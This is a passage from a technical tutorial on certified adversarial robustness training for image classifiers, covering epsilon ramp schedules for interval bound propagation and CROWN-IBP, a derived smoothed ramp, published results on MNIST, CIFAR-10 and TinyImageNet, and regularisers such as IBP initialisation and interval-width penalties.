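A ramp that begins at zero already includes a stretch of nearly ordinary training, which a long clean phase partly duplicates. With one clean epoch, the plain IBP networks of Shi and colleagues reached a verified error of 67.01% at 8/255, slightly below the 68.44% that Gowal and colleagues obtained with interval bounds after 160 clean epochs. The comparison is rough because Shi and colleagues also used batch normalisation in every layer, but it shows that good results do not require a long clean phase. Neither team reports an experiment that varies the clean phase alone. One epoch is a reasonable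 default, with more if the network still classifies poorly when the radius starts to grow.

### Length and shape of the ramp

The length of the ramp matters more, and lengthening it takes more compute. Ramps for CIFAR-10 range from 20 to 1,600 epochs, and shortening the ramp usually raises the verified error. The radius should change at every training step, not once per epoch. In a 20-epoch ramp to 8/255, a radius that changes once per epoch jumps by 0.4/255 each time, and the first jump comes before the network has trained on any intervals of nonzero width.

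The simplest shape is a straight line, as in the 2018 schedule, and its only setting is its length. Its drawback is that the radius grows as fast at the beginning, when the intervals are most prone to explode, as it does later.

Shi and colleagues instead used a smoothed ramp from auto_LiRPA, a software library for computing bounds on neural networks. Xu, Shi and colleagues introduced the library in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020). Shi and colleagues describe the radius as growing "exponentially" during the first quarter of the ramp and linearly afterwards, so that it stays small for longer at the start and training is more stable, but they give no formula. The growth cannot be strictly exponential, because an exponential curve is never zero and the ramp starts at zero, but a power of p has the right shape.

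Suppose the early part is a fourth power that joins the line without a jump or a kink. Write s for the radius as a fraction of its final value. The early part is then s = a · p⁴, and three facts determine a:

- At the join, p = 1/4, the curve has reached a/256.
- Its slope there is 4a · (1/4)³ = a/16, and the line has to continue at this slope.
- The line covers the remaining three quarters of the ramp, so it adds (3/4) · (a/16) = 12a/256.

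The two parts must add up to 1, so 13a/256 = 1 and a = 256/13. The whole ramp is therefore

s = (256/13) · p⁴ for p up to 1/4

s = (16p − 3)/13 from there on

A quarter of the way through the ramp, where the quartic section joins the linear one, the radius is 1/13 (about 8%) of its final value, compared with 25% for a fully linear ramp. The exponent of four is an assumption. With an exponent of three, the radius at this point would be 1/10 of its final value, and with an exponent of two it would be 1/7.

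| Fraction of ramp completed | Linear ramp to 8/255 | Smoothed ramp to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80/255 | 0.02/255 |
| 0.25 | 2.00/255 | 0.62/255 |
| 0.5 | 4.00/255 | 3.08/255 |
| 0.75 | 6.00/255 | 5.54/255 |
| 1 | 8.00/255 | 8.00/255 |

A tenth of the way through the ramp, the linear radius is about 50 times the smoothed one. The smoothed ramp makes up for this later by climbing about 23% faster than the linear one (16/13 times its rate). This is worthwhile if the early part of the ramp is the dangerous part, as the measurements of interval widths suggest. Shi and colleagues do not compare the two shapes, so the case for smoothing rests on this reasoning and not on a measured gain.

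The two schedules differ less than the table suggests, because Shi and colleagues do not use κ. Their certified loss contains only the worst-case term, which has full weight from the start. If the pressure to narrow the intervals is again taken as proportional to ε · (1 − κ), then after a quarter of the ramp it is at about 8% of its final value under the smoothed ramp and about 6% under the linear ramp with a falling κ. Either method alone therefore keeps the early pressure low. Using both would reduce it to about 2% at that point, which would waste much of the first quarter and make the pressure rise more steeply afterward.

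### Where the radius should stop

Any network certified at a large radius is also certified at every smaller one, so training above the target radius never invalidates a certificate. The extra margin can help because a network that can only just be certified on its training images at the target radius will fail on many slightly harder test images. Gowal and colleagues state that networks trained at larger radii generalised better, and they trained at 10% above the target radius on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

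On MNIST the best surplus was much larger. Gowal and colleagues trained networks at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, tested each one at many radii, and reported the training radius that gave the lowest verified error for each target:

| Target radius | Best training radius | Standard error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.06% | 2.23% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.66% | 4.48% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.66% | 8.05% |
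| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.66% | 14.88% |

The network trained at 0.4 was the best for three of the four targets. Since 0.4 was the largest radius they tried, an even larger one might have done better for the largest targets. They selected the best networks on test results, which slightly overstates those networks' performance. The benefit of training at a radius larger than the target also depends on the training method. When they trained networks with the linear bounds of Wong, Schmidt and colleagues, the best training radius equalled the target for targets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

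Papers disagree about whether to train above the target radius on CIFAR-10. Shi and colleagues found that a training radius of 1.1 times the target brought little improvement, and they cite the same observation from Lee, Lee and colleagues, in *Loss Landscape Matters* (2021). They therefore trained at exactly the target radius. Neither they nor Gowal and colleagues, who chose the 10% surplus, give figures to support their choice, so the size of the effect is unknown. Both may be right about their own networks, because the 2018 networks trained for 3,200 epochs and the later ones for at most 160. A network that trains on each image at least twenty times as often has more opportunity to overfit, which is the problem that a surplus is supposed to relieve.

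A surplus also lowers accuracy on unperturbed images, and the loss differs between datasets. On MNIST, raising the training radius from 0.2 to 0.4 increased the standard error by only 0.6 percentage points. The increase was larger on CIFAR-10, where De Bartolomeis and colleagues trained networks with the method of Shi and colleagues and measured a standard error of about 45% at 4/255 and 54% at 8/255. At that rate, the extra 0.8/255 of the 2018 schedule would add nearly two points. On CIFAR-10 it therefore makes sense to start with a training radius equal to the target and add a surplus only if it lowers the verified error on held-out images. On MNIST, a surplus is worth trying from the start.

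A common mistake is to rescale the pixels but not the radius, which unintentionally changes the final radius. Training code for colour images usually rescales each colour channel by its mean and standard deviation before the first layer, so the radius has to be divided by the same standard deviation. The difference is large enough to distort comparisons between papers. Mirman and colleagues reported CIFAR-10 results at a radius of 0.03, and they confirmed to Gowal and colleagues that this radius applied to rescaled pixels. On the original scale from 0 to 1, it corresponds to roughly 2/255, or 0.008, whereas a radius of 0.03 on that scale would be nearly 8/255.

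### Time at full radius and learning-rate drops

The network needs time at the final radius because the objective changes slightly at every step while ε grows, so the weights are always adapting to a moving target. The objective stays fixed long enough for the loss to reach a low value only in the full-radius phase. Gowal and colleagues gave this phase 45% of training on CIFAR-10 and 80% on MNIST. Shi and colleagues gave it about half of their 160-epoch schedule on CIFAR-10 and 70% of the 70-epoch one.

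The exact split between the ramp and full-radius training seems to matter little once both phases have a reasonable length. Shi and colleagues trained a seven-layer network on TinyImageNet with plain IBP for 80 epochs in total. When they cut the epochs at full radius from 69 to 59 and lengthened the ramp by ten, the verified error changed from 82.92% to 82.84%. These are single runs, so a difference this small could be chance.

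Anyone who saves the best network from a training run should choose only among networks from the full-radius phase. Shi and colleagues note that verified error can rise during the ramp simply because ε is increasing, so a network saved halfway through may look better than the final one only because its training radius was smaller.

Every schedule for which these papers list learning-rate drops places them after the ramp. In the 2018 schedule for CIFAR-10, the radius stops growing at step 55,000 and the learning rate falls to a tenth at step 60,000. Shi and colleagues wait longer, finishing the ramp after 81 epochs of a 160-epoch schedule and cutting the learning rate to a fifth after epoch 120 and again after epoch 140. The schedules for linear bounds halve the learning rate every ten epochs, but only once the radius has reached its final value.

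Dropping the learning rate before the ramp ends limits how far the weights can move while the radius is still growing. All of these IBP schedules use the Adam optimiser, which rescales each update so that a weight typically moves by no more than about the learning rate in one step. During the second half of the 2018 ramp on CIFAR-10, the radius doubles from 4.4/255 to 8.8/255 over 25,000 steps. At a learning rate of 0.001, a weight can move a total of up to about 25 in that time. If the learning rate had dropped to 0.0001 at the halfway point, the limit would have been 2.5, and the network would have been more likely to adapt too slowly to the growing radius. Neither Gowal and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues report trying an early drop, so nobody has measured how much harm it does in these settings.

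After the ramp, a lower learning rate helps because smaller steps let the weights settle. Anyone who lengthens the ramp has to delay the learning-rate drops by the same number of steps. If the CIFAR-10 ramp grew from 50,000 to 60,000 steps and nothing else changed, it would end at step 65,000. The radius would still rise by 0.7/255 over the last 5,000 steps of the ramp, but the learning rate would be a tenth of what was intended.

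### The complete procedure

The following pseudocode covers both ramp shapes and both ways of weighting the clean loss. The 2018 schedule uses a linear ramp, with κ going from 1 to 0.5. The schedule of Shi and colleagues uses a smoothed ramp, with κ at 0 throughout, and the early part of the ramp is assumed to follow a fourth power. The pseudocode omits their penalties on wide intervals and inactive neurons.

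```
for step = 0, 1, ..., total_steps − 1:

    # fraction of the ramp completed
    p = (step − clean_steps) / ramp_steps
    p = min(max(p, 0), 1)

    # shape of the ramp
    if shape is linear:
        s = p
    else if p < 1/4:
        s = (256/13) · p^4
    else:
        s = (16·p − 3) / 13

    radius = s · final_radius
    kappa  = start_kappa + p · (final_kappa − start_kappa)

    # drop_steps must all lie after clean_steps + ramp_steps
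    drops = how many entries of drop_steps are ≤ step
    rate  = start_rate · drop_factor^drops

    images, labels = next training batch
    half_width     = radius / channel_std

    fit  = cross_entropy(network(images), labels)
    spec = cross_entropy(worst_logits(network, images, half_width, labels), labels)

    loss = kappa · fit + (1 − kappa) · spec
    update the weights with Adam at learning rate rate
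```

channel_std is the standard deviation used to rescale each colour channel, and it equals 1 if the code leaves the pixels on their original scale. During the clean phase, the program can skip computing the bounds. Shi and colleagues also limit the size of the gradient to 10 so that a single batch with very wide intervals cannot change the weights too much.

As a guide to the usual proportions, the table lists published lengths for the clean phase, the ramp and the full-radius phase, in that order, in epochs. De Bartolomeis and colleagues ran IBP and CROWN-IBP with auto_LiRPA, using settings they attribute to the methods' authors.

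| Settings | Dataset | Phases in epochs | Learning rate drops after epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | MNIST | 0 + 20 + 50 | 50 and 60 |
| Shi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 1 + 80 + 79 | 120 and 140 |
| Shi and colleagues | TinyImageNet | 1 + 20 + 59 | 60 and 70 |
| De Bartolomeis and colleagues, IBP and CROWN-IBP | MNIST | 10 + 50 + 140 | 130 and 190 |
| De Bartolomeis and colleagues, IBP and CROWN-IBP | CIFAR-10 | 100 + 800 + 1,100 | 1,400 and 1,700 |
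| De Bartolomeis and colleagues, IBP and CROWN-IBP | TinyImageNet | 100 + 400 + 100 | none listed |

For a first attempt on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the 1 + 80 + 79 schedule is the sensible choice. Shi and colleagues estimate that plain IBP takes about 2.4 hours with it on a single graphics card, so a failed run wastes little time. They start at a learning rate of 0.0005 with batches of 128 images, and they put batch normalisation after every layer except the output. If the network collapses to a constant answer during the ramp, the ramp length and starting learning rate are the first settings to change. Adjusting the final radius can wait until a network has trained successfully at the target.

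## Changing the bounds while the radius grows

The schedules described so far increase the radius but use interval bounds throughout the ramp. Those bounds are loosest early in training, so Zhang and colleagues' method, CROWN-IBP, starts the ramp with tighter linear bounds and shifts to pure interval bounds by the end.

### Linear bounds on a ReLU

Unlike IBP, a linear relaxation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. It does so by enclosing the ReLU between two straight lines. If a neuron's input h lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the lines are

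α·h ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ u/(u − l) · (h − l)

If l = −1 and u = 3, the ReLU's values at the two ends are 0 and 3, and the upper line joining them is 0.75·(h + 1). The lower line passes through the origin and may have any slope α from 0 to 1. CROWN uses a slope of 1 if u is larger than |l| and 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lines. Here the slope is 1 and the area is 2. A slope of 0 would give an area of 6, and IBP's rectangle has an area of 12. Active and inactive neurons need no relaxation.

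The benefit appears when neurons share inputs, as in the two-neuron example from the first section. At ε = 0.08 both neurons are active, so the margin is exactly 3x₁ − x₂ − 1. Its lowest value in the perturbation region is 0.08, so the linear bound certifies the input, which the IBP bound of −0.08 could not do. At ε = 0.12 the first neuron's input ranges from −0.04 to 0.44, so the neuron is unstable. CROWN replaces its ReLU with the lower line h₁ and gets a bound of −0.08, which is closer to the true worst margin of −0.04 than the IBP bound of −0.24.

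Linear bounds can be looser than IBP bounds. With l = −1 and u = 3, the lower line falls to −1, although a ReLU is never negative and IBP correctly gives 0. This probably partly explains why CROWN could certify almost none of the test images for the MNIST network that Zhang and colleagues trained with IBP at ε = 0.4.

Wong and Kolter used a relaxation of this kind to certify an error below 5.8% on MNIST at ε = 0.1. Their lower line has the same slope as the upper one, whereas CROWN chooses the slope for each neuron.

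### How CROWN-IBP combines the two bounds

CROWN-IBP first runs ordinary IBP forward through the network to get limits l and u on each ReLU's input, which determine the ReLU's two lines. A backward pass then starts from the margin, written as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. It replaces each ReLU with its lower line where the weight is positive and its upper line where the weight is negative, then substitutes in the preceding linear layer. It repeats these steps until the bound is a weighted sum of pixels. Setting each pixel to the end of its range that minimizes this sum gives the lower bound on the margin.

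Full CROWN needs much more computation because it runs a backward pass for every neuron in every layer to get tighter values of l and u. For L layers of n neurons, the computation grows as L²n³. CROWN-IBP runs the backward pass only for the margins, so with K classes its computation grows as Ln²K.

Training uses a weighted average of the two lower bounds:

m = β · (linear bound) + (1 − β) · (IBP bound)

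β = 1 − p

As before, p is the completed fraction of the ramp. An average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so the cross-entropy computed from m is still at least the true worst loss. In the two-neuron example at ε = 0.08, the bounds are 0.08 and −0.08, so β = 0.5 gives m = 0. The clean loss still has weight κ.

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Zhang and colleagues trained for 3,200 epochs, with a clean phase of 320 epochs and a linear ramp of 1,600:

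| Epoch | ε | β |
|---|---|---|
| 320 | 0 | 1 |
| 720 | 2.2/255 | 0.75 |
| 1,120 | 4.4/255 | 0.5 |
| 1,520 | 6.6/255 | 0.25 |
| 1,920 to 3,200 | 8.8/255 | 0 |

They also tracked the average difference between the two bounds during the ramp. The linear bound was much tighter at first, but the difference shrank almost to zero as the weights adapted to interval arithmetic. Therefore, dropping the linear bound hardly changes the loss by the time β reaches zero.

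### Results and cost

CROWN-IBP gave the best verified errors of its time on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table compares it with IBP networks that Zhang and colleagues trained with the same architecture and κ schedule. At a radius of 2/255, the researchers kept β at 1 throughout.

| Dataset and target radius | IBP standard error | IBP verified error | CROWN-IBP standard error | CROWN-IBP verified error |
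|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 2.12% | 8.47% | 1.82% | 7.02% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 2.74% | 14.80% | 2.17% | 12.06% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 38.54% | 55.21% | 28.48% | 46.03% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 59.41% | 71.22% | 54.02% | 66.94% |

CROWN-IBP reached a verified error of 66.94% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with the 68.44% that Gowal and colleagues had published for IBP. However, Gowal and colleagues told Zhang and colleagues that their result required an additional adversarial training loss, and that IBP alone gave 73.52%. CROWN-IBP's improvement over IBP alone is therefore larger than the difference between the published figures. Shi and colleagues improved on CROWN-IBP's result in 2021, reaching 65.03% with interval bounds alone after improving the initialisation, batch normalisation and regularisation.

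Zhang and colleagues also compared IBP and CROWN-IBP on eight medium-sized CIFAR-10 architectures at 8/255, with κ falling from 1 to 0.5. The median verified error was slightly lower with CROWN-IBP (74.69%) than with IBP (75.59%). The worst IBP network had a verified error of 97.93%, so its training had practically failed, while the worst CROWN-IBP network had 76.66%. In this experiment, the tighter early bounds helped mainly by preventing this failure.

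CROWN-IBP took about 1.5 to 3.5 times as long to train as IBP. On one MNIST network, IBP needed 17 minutes, CROWN-IBP 61 minutes, and the purely linear method of Wong, Schmidt and colleagues almost 45 hours. CROWN-IBP does the additional work only during the ramp, because β is zero afterwards. This work also increases with the number of classes. The backward pass handles up to 9 margins per image on CIFAR-10 but 199 on TinyImageNet.

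Xu and colleagues removed this dependence in the 2020 paper that introduced auto_LiRPA. Their technique, loss fusion, treats the loss as the network's last layer. Cross-entropy is the logarithm of

S = 1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ)

where mᵢ is the margin over wrong class i. CROWN-IBP bounds every margin separately and inserts the results into this formula. Loss fusion bounds S directly, so the backward pass starts from one number per image, however many classes there are.

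It also gives a tighter bound, because different margins may reach their minimum at different inputs. Suppose two margins are 1 + x and 1 − x, where x lies between −1 and 1. Each can fall to 0, so bounding them separately gives S ≤ 3 and a loss of at most 1.10. But the margins add up to 2. For a margin m between 0 and 2, exp(−m) is at most 1 − 0.432m, so S is at most 1 + 2 − 0.432 · 2 = 2.14. This bounds the loss by 0.76, its true maximum here.

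Shi and colleagues say that, with loss fusion, a CROWN-IBP training step takes about as much computation as a standard training step. Total computation was still high because Xu and colleagues trained for 2,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, including 900 for the clean phase and the ramp.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse

In most experiments, keeping the linear bounds until the end of training gives worse networks, so computation is not the only reason to drop them. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same networks with five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. The five include DeepZ, which is equivalent to Wong and Kolter's relaxation, and hBox, which keeps exact linear expressions for stable neurons but replaces each unstable neuron with its interval.

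| Relaxation | Tightness score | Continuous loss | Low sensitivity | Certified, MNIST at 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP with β = 1 | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% | out of memory |

The tightness score measures how many images each relaxation certifies on one ordinarily trained MNIST network over a range of radii. The order of the relaxations in the results is almost the reverse of their order by this score.

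For any weights, hBox certifies every image that IBP certifies. Verifying the IBP-trained MNIST network with hBox would therefore certify at least 86.8% of the images, yet training with hBox itself reached only 83.7%. The problem is in the optimisation, because better weights for hBox exist and gradient descent did not find them. Jovanović and colleagues prove more generally that, with a perfect optimiser, a strictly tighter relaxation could never do worse than a looser one.

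Zhang and colleagues suggested that linear relaxations make the weights too small. They trained a small MNIST network with the method of Wong, Schmidt and colleagues while ε rose from 0 to 0.3 over 60 epochs. The weights in the second convolutional layer did not grow, and from about ε = 0.2 they shrank slightly while the verified error rose. Under CROWN-IBP the weights kept growing and the verified error rose much less. These results do not explain why the optimiser keeps the weights small under linear relaxations.

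Jovanović and colleagues look for the cause in the shape of the loss, starting with its continuity. In a version of their example, a neuron receives x + w, where x lies between −ε and ε and w is a weight, and the output is ReLU(x + w) + 1. When w is zero or slightly negative, CROWN uses a lower slope of 0 and the output's lower bound is 1. When w is slightly positive, the slope switches to 1 and the bound becomes 1 + w − ε. The bound jumps by ε at w = 0, although the true minimum stays at 1. With ε = 1 and w = 0.1, the bound is 0.1, and its gradient does not reflect that lowering w to 0 would raise the bound to 1. In a large network, each unstable neuron can cause such a jump with CROWN, but not with IBP or DeepZ.

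Their second property, sensitivity, measures how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. They move the first layer's weights a distance δ along the gradient and write the output bounds as a ratio of two polynomials in δ. The sensitivity is the degree of these polynomials. It is 1 for IBP and hBox, whose bounds are piecewise linear. In DeepZ and CROWN, the slope u/(u − l) already depends on δ, and every later layer combines many such fractions. For three linear layers of 100 neurons each, the formula gives a maximum degree of 60,000. Actual networks may stay far below this, but a function of high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

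In a second paper from 2021, *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues emphasise smoothness, meaning how little the loss varies along the training path. Jovanović and colleagues object that the paper's theory assumes a loss without jumps, which excludes CROWN, CROWN-IBP and hBox. The two explanations are compatible in practice, since a loss with jumps also varies a lot along the path. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) plotted the losses of a PGD-trained convolutional network while moving its weights in one direction. The IBP loss was continuous and smooth, while the CROWN and CROWN-IBP losses had jumps and changed sharply when the weights moved slightly.

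The table of relaxations is weak evidence for these explanations. IBP is the only relaxation in the table with both favourable properties, so any other advantage unique to IBP would explain its results equally well. The properties also don't predict the order of the other relaxations. The discontinuous hBox does better than the sensitive DeepZ in the MNIST results above, but does worse on a fully connected MNIST network, with 57.0% against DeepZ's 64.2%.

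Jovanović and colleagues isolated the effect of the jumps in a more controlled experiment. They loosened IBP by widening every interval by a fixed amount before each ReLU. In other versions, the amount jumped up and down as the interval's limits changed but never exceeded the fixed amount, so these versions were tighter but discontinuous. With a maximum widening of 1.5, the continuous version certified 77.3% of MNIST images on average over four runs. The version with the fewest jumps certified 79.6%, and the version with the most jumps certified 11.3%, about the share a network would get right by always answering "one". Discontinuity alone can therefore ruin training, but when there are few jumps, the benefit of tighter bounds can outweigh the harm.

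Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the linear relaxations, for example by fixing CROWN's lower slope at 1. That removed the jumps caused by switching slopes but introduced new ones where neurons become inactive. None of their modified relaxations beat IBP.

### When to keep the linear bounds

Zhang and colleagues made an exception for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where they kept β at 1 to the end of training because linear methods were already ahead of IBP at that radius. They reached a verified error of 46.03%, nine percentage points lower than with their IBP network and about equal to the 46.11% that Wong, Schmidt and colleagues had obtained with linear bounds alone. Zhang and colleagues do not report a run at 2/255 in which β falls to zero, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from keeping the linear bounds and how much from starting with them.

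One explanation is the size of the jumps. In the one-weight example the jump equals ε, so it is a quarter as large at 2/255 as at 8/255. The smaller jump makes the loss less rough, while the bounds are still tighter than interval bounds, and the network has to lose less accuracy to become certifiable.

The pressure towards small weights may also help at small radii, where overfitting is a greater risk. Zhang and colleagues reported that a CROWN-IBP network for MNIST at ε = 0.1 had a verified error of 0.01% on the training images and 5.63% on the test images. Adding a penalty on the absolute size of the weights lowered the verified test error to 3.60%.

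The same reasoning suggests why moving β from 1 to 0 works at large radii. The linear bound has full weight when ε is near zero and its jumps are tiny, and no weight when its jumps would be largest. In the one-weight example, the jump in the mixed bound is β · ε. On a linear ramp this is proportional to p · (1 − p), so it never exceeds a quarter of the jump CROWN alone would have at the final radius.

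### Smoothing the loss instead

If rough losses are what prevents training with tight bounds, removing the roughness should make tight bounds useful. Balauca and colleagues tested this with Gaussian loss smoothing. They replace the loss at weights θ with its average over random weights near θ:

L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + σz), where z is standard normal noise

Balauca and colleagues prove that the smoothed loss is continuous and differentiable everywhere if the original does not grow too fast, and that local optima become less sharp. In the one-weight example with ε = 1, the bound's slope at w = 0.1 is +1, so gradient ascent on the bound moves away from the jump. Averaging with σ = 0.5 changes the slope to about −0.20, and ascent then moves towards the higher side. With σ = 1 the slope is about +0.14, so ascent moves away from the jump again. On a three-layer convolutional network, they found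 a similarly narrow useful range. A σ of 0.000001 left a false minimum in the CROWN loss, 0.00005 removed it, and 0.0005 made the loss almost flat.

The exact average is too expensive to compute, so they estimate its gradient in two ways. PGPE (policy gradients with parameter-based exploration) evaluates the loss at randomly perturbed weights and needs no gradients of the bounds. Randomised gradient smoothing (RGS) uses gradients at perturbed weights and is up to 40 times faster. Their main comparison gives these certified accuracies:

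| Relaxation | Ordinary gradient | PGPE | RGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.46% |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76% | 90.23% | 90.71% |
| CROWN | 90.04% | 91.53% | 91.88% |

Smoothing reverses the order, so the tightest relaxation becomes the best. It improves both linear relaxations but makes IBP worse, as one would expect if IBP had little roughness to remove and smoothing only made its gradients noisier. The best smoothed result is just 0.65 points above ordinary IBP, so this is stronger evidence about the cause of the problem than about the practical value of smoothing.

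The result also helps to separate two problems that a ramp might address, jumps in the loss and poor starting weights. Smoothing changes the loss at a given radius, whereas a ramp changes the weights from which training at that radius begins. A ramp keeps the jumps small at first, but they grow to full size with ε and remain throughout the full-radius phase. That would explain why the linear method of Wong, Schmidt and colleagues deteriorated at larger radii despite its 60-epoch ramp. The IBP loss has no jumps at any radius, yet training on it from random weights still fails at large radii because the intervals explode. A ramp therefore seems to help IBP by providing better starting weights, and it cannot replace smoothing for relaxations whose final loss is rough. This comparison does not settle whether smoothing could replace the ramp.

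### Gradual changes to the neurons and layers

Other certified methods also move from an easy training problem to a hard one, but by changing something other than the radius. In *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, Bohang Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021) built networks from neurons that each output the largest absolute difference between an input and its weight. If no input changes by more than ε, neither does the neuron's output. The same holds for the whole network, so an image is certified, without bound propagation, whenever the correct class leads by more than 2ε.

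These neurons are hard to train because only the largest difference affects the output, so only one weight per neuron receives a gradient. Bohang Zhang and colleagues therefore replace the maximum with the ℓp distance, (Σ|xᵢ − wᵢ|^p)^(1/p), during training and raise p gradually. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Bohang Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) explains that this gives many weights an approximate gradient. For differences of 0.5 and 0.4, the second weight's gradient is 80% as large as the first's at p = 2, 21% at p = 8 and practically zero at p = 100. But the certificate requires the true maximum, for which a neuron's output can change by at most ε. At p = 8, the output of a neuron with 784 inputs can change by up to 2.3ε, so p has to grow until the excess over ε is negligible.

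Balunović and Vechev, in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (2020), instead work through the network layer by layer. They begin with ordinary adversarial training, then freeze the first layer, compute a convex region that contains all its possible outputs, and train the later layers against attacks inside that region. Each further stage freezes one more layer and moves the attacks one layer deeper. The bounds cover more of the network at each stage, and the layers still in training start with weights that already resist the previous stage's attacks.

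## How long the ramp must be

The early CIFAR-10 schedules had ramps of 800 to 1,600 epochs and took a long time to run. Based on the timings that Shi and colleagues list, the IBP run of Gowal and colleagues would take about 45 hours on a single graphics card, the CROWN-IBP run of Xu and colleagues about 58, and the original CROWN-IBP about 101. Almost all of this time comes from the number of epochs. Much shorter ramps have worked in later experiments, though how short a ramp can be depends on the network, the dataset and the other terms in the loss.

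### A penalty on wide intervals

Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues (2019), in *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, tried to speed up the ramp by adding a term to the loss:

L = κ · fit + (1 − κ) · specification + Σₖ ‖uₖ − lₖ‖²

Here lₖ and uₖ are the lower and upper bounds of all neurons in layer k, so the extra term is the sum of the squared interval widths over the whole network. In plain IBP, the gradient reaches the hidden layers only through the worst-case logits. The extra term acts on each layer directly and penalizes wide intervals even where the logit bounds are still far too loose to certify anything.

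Their clearest test is on MNIST at ε = 0.4, with the smallest of Gowal and colleagues' three networks. They increased the radius 2.5 times as fast as the 2018 schedule, which would shorten the ramp from 10,000 steps to 4,000. Plain IBP did not converge, but training with the extra term did. They also found that the interval widths in the hidden layers settled down without any explicit penalty when plain IBP converged, but not in the failed run. This fits the explanation that a ramp works by giving the weights time to adapt to interval arithmetic.

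On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, plain IBP stalled even at the original pace. The largest network's standard error soon fell to about 20%, but its verified error stayed at 100% for more than 100 epochs. With the extra term, the verified error fell steadily. Morawiecki and colleagues report that the original CIFAR-10 ramp lasted 150 epochs, not 1,600. If their ramp also lasted 150 epochs, most of the stall happened before the network had trained at 4/255, which would make a verified error of 100% at that radius less alarming. The extra term still clearly sped up the tightening.

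Morawiecki and colleagues' CIFAR-10 radii are also doubtful. At 8/255, they report a verified error of 60.12% for their smallest network, which has two convolutional layers. The best of the much larger networks in CTBENCH, which Mao and colleagues tuned carefully five years later, has a higher error of 64.59%. Morawiecki and colleagues rescale each colour channel and may not have rescaled the radius to match, in which case their 8/255 would really be roughly 2/255. The comparison between their two methods would still be fair, but at smaller radii than stated. They did not rescale the MNIST images, so that experiment does not have this problem.

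With the full 2018 schedule, the extra term made little difference to the final verified error on MNIST. The error rose from 20.74% to 21.31% on the small network, fell from 17.50% to 16.53% on the medium one, and rose from 15.01% to 15.58% on the large one. The term therefore made a fast ramp possible but did not improve much on a slow one. It also raised the small network's standard error from 2.62% to 7.24%. One likely reason is that the term stays in the loss at full strength until the end of training and competes with classification throughout.

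### Starting weights that keep intervals narrow

Shi and colleagues made three changes to IBP training: new starting weights, batch normalisation in every layer except the output, and two penalties that fade out as the radius grows.

The starting weights, which they call IBP initialisation, make the difference gain equal to 1 in every layer. They draw each weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The average absolute value of such a weight is σ√(2/π), so a layer with n inputs per neuron has the gain

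(n/2) · σ · √(2/π)

Setting this to 1 gives

σ = √(2π) / n

For n = 576, σ is about 0.0044, compared with 0.024 for the Xavier initialisation. In 100 random trials, the average gains were between 1.00 and 1.01 at every layer size tested.

IBP initialisation prevents enormous intervals, but it also shrinks the ordinary values. Its difference gain is 1, and with n = 576 the spread of a neuron's ordinary input is about √(2π/576), or 0.10, times the typical size of the values entering the layer. Under Xavier initialisation, the difference gain is 6 and the corresponding factor is 0.58. In both cases, the intervals grow about ten times as much as the ordinary values (1/0.10 and 6/0.58), so IBP initialisation does not make the intervals much narrower relative to the differences between classes.

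The effect of IBP initialisation is also short-lived. In the first epoch on CIFAR-10, it lowered the logarithm of the ratio between CNN-7's last-layer and input widths from 16.29 to 11.56, a factor of about 110 if the logarithm is natural. Within the first five epochs, the difference shrank to a factor of about two.

The size of the Adam updates may be one reason. In the fully connected layer with 32,768 inputs per neuron, σ is about 0.00008 and the learning rate is 0.0005, so the first update can move a weight by about six times its typical starting size. If every weight in the layer had an absolute value of 0.0005, the gain would be about 8.

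### Batch normalisation and fading penalties

Shi and colleagues apply batch normalisation by computing each neuron's average and spread from the unperturbed images in a batch, then using them to shift and rescale both limits of the neuron's interval. Subtracting the average moves the intervals towards zero, so fewer neurons are inactive. Earlier networks had batch normalisation in only some layers, or in none. Xu and colleagues' CNN-7, for example, had it after the convolutions but not after the hidden fully connected layer.

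The first penalty limits the interval widths. Let Δ₀ be the average width at the input and Δᵢ the average width at hidden layer i. With the tolerance that Shi and colleagues use, the penalty is

tightness penalty = average over hidden layers of max(0, 1 − 2Δ₀/Δᵢ)

A layer adds to the penalty only when its intervals are more than twice as wide as the input's. It adds 0.5 at four times the input's width and 0.98 at 100 times, but never more than 1. Morawiecki and colleagues' term has no upper limit, so very wide intervals can make it far larger than the classification loss.

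The limit means that the penalty does little to narrow extremely wide intervals. Halving a width from 1,000 to 500 times the input's lowers a layer's contribution by only 0.002. This may be why Shi and colleagues find that IBP initialisation helps the penalty work. Batch normalisation also helps, because without it, training could lower the penalty just by making all the network's values small.

The second penalty balances active and inactive neurons. For each layer, Shi and colleagues take the centre of every neuron's interval and calculate two ratios:

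α = (sum of the centres of active neurons) / −(sum of the centres of inactive neurons)

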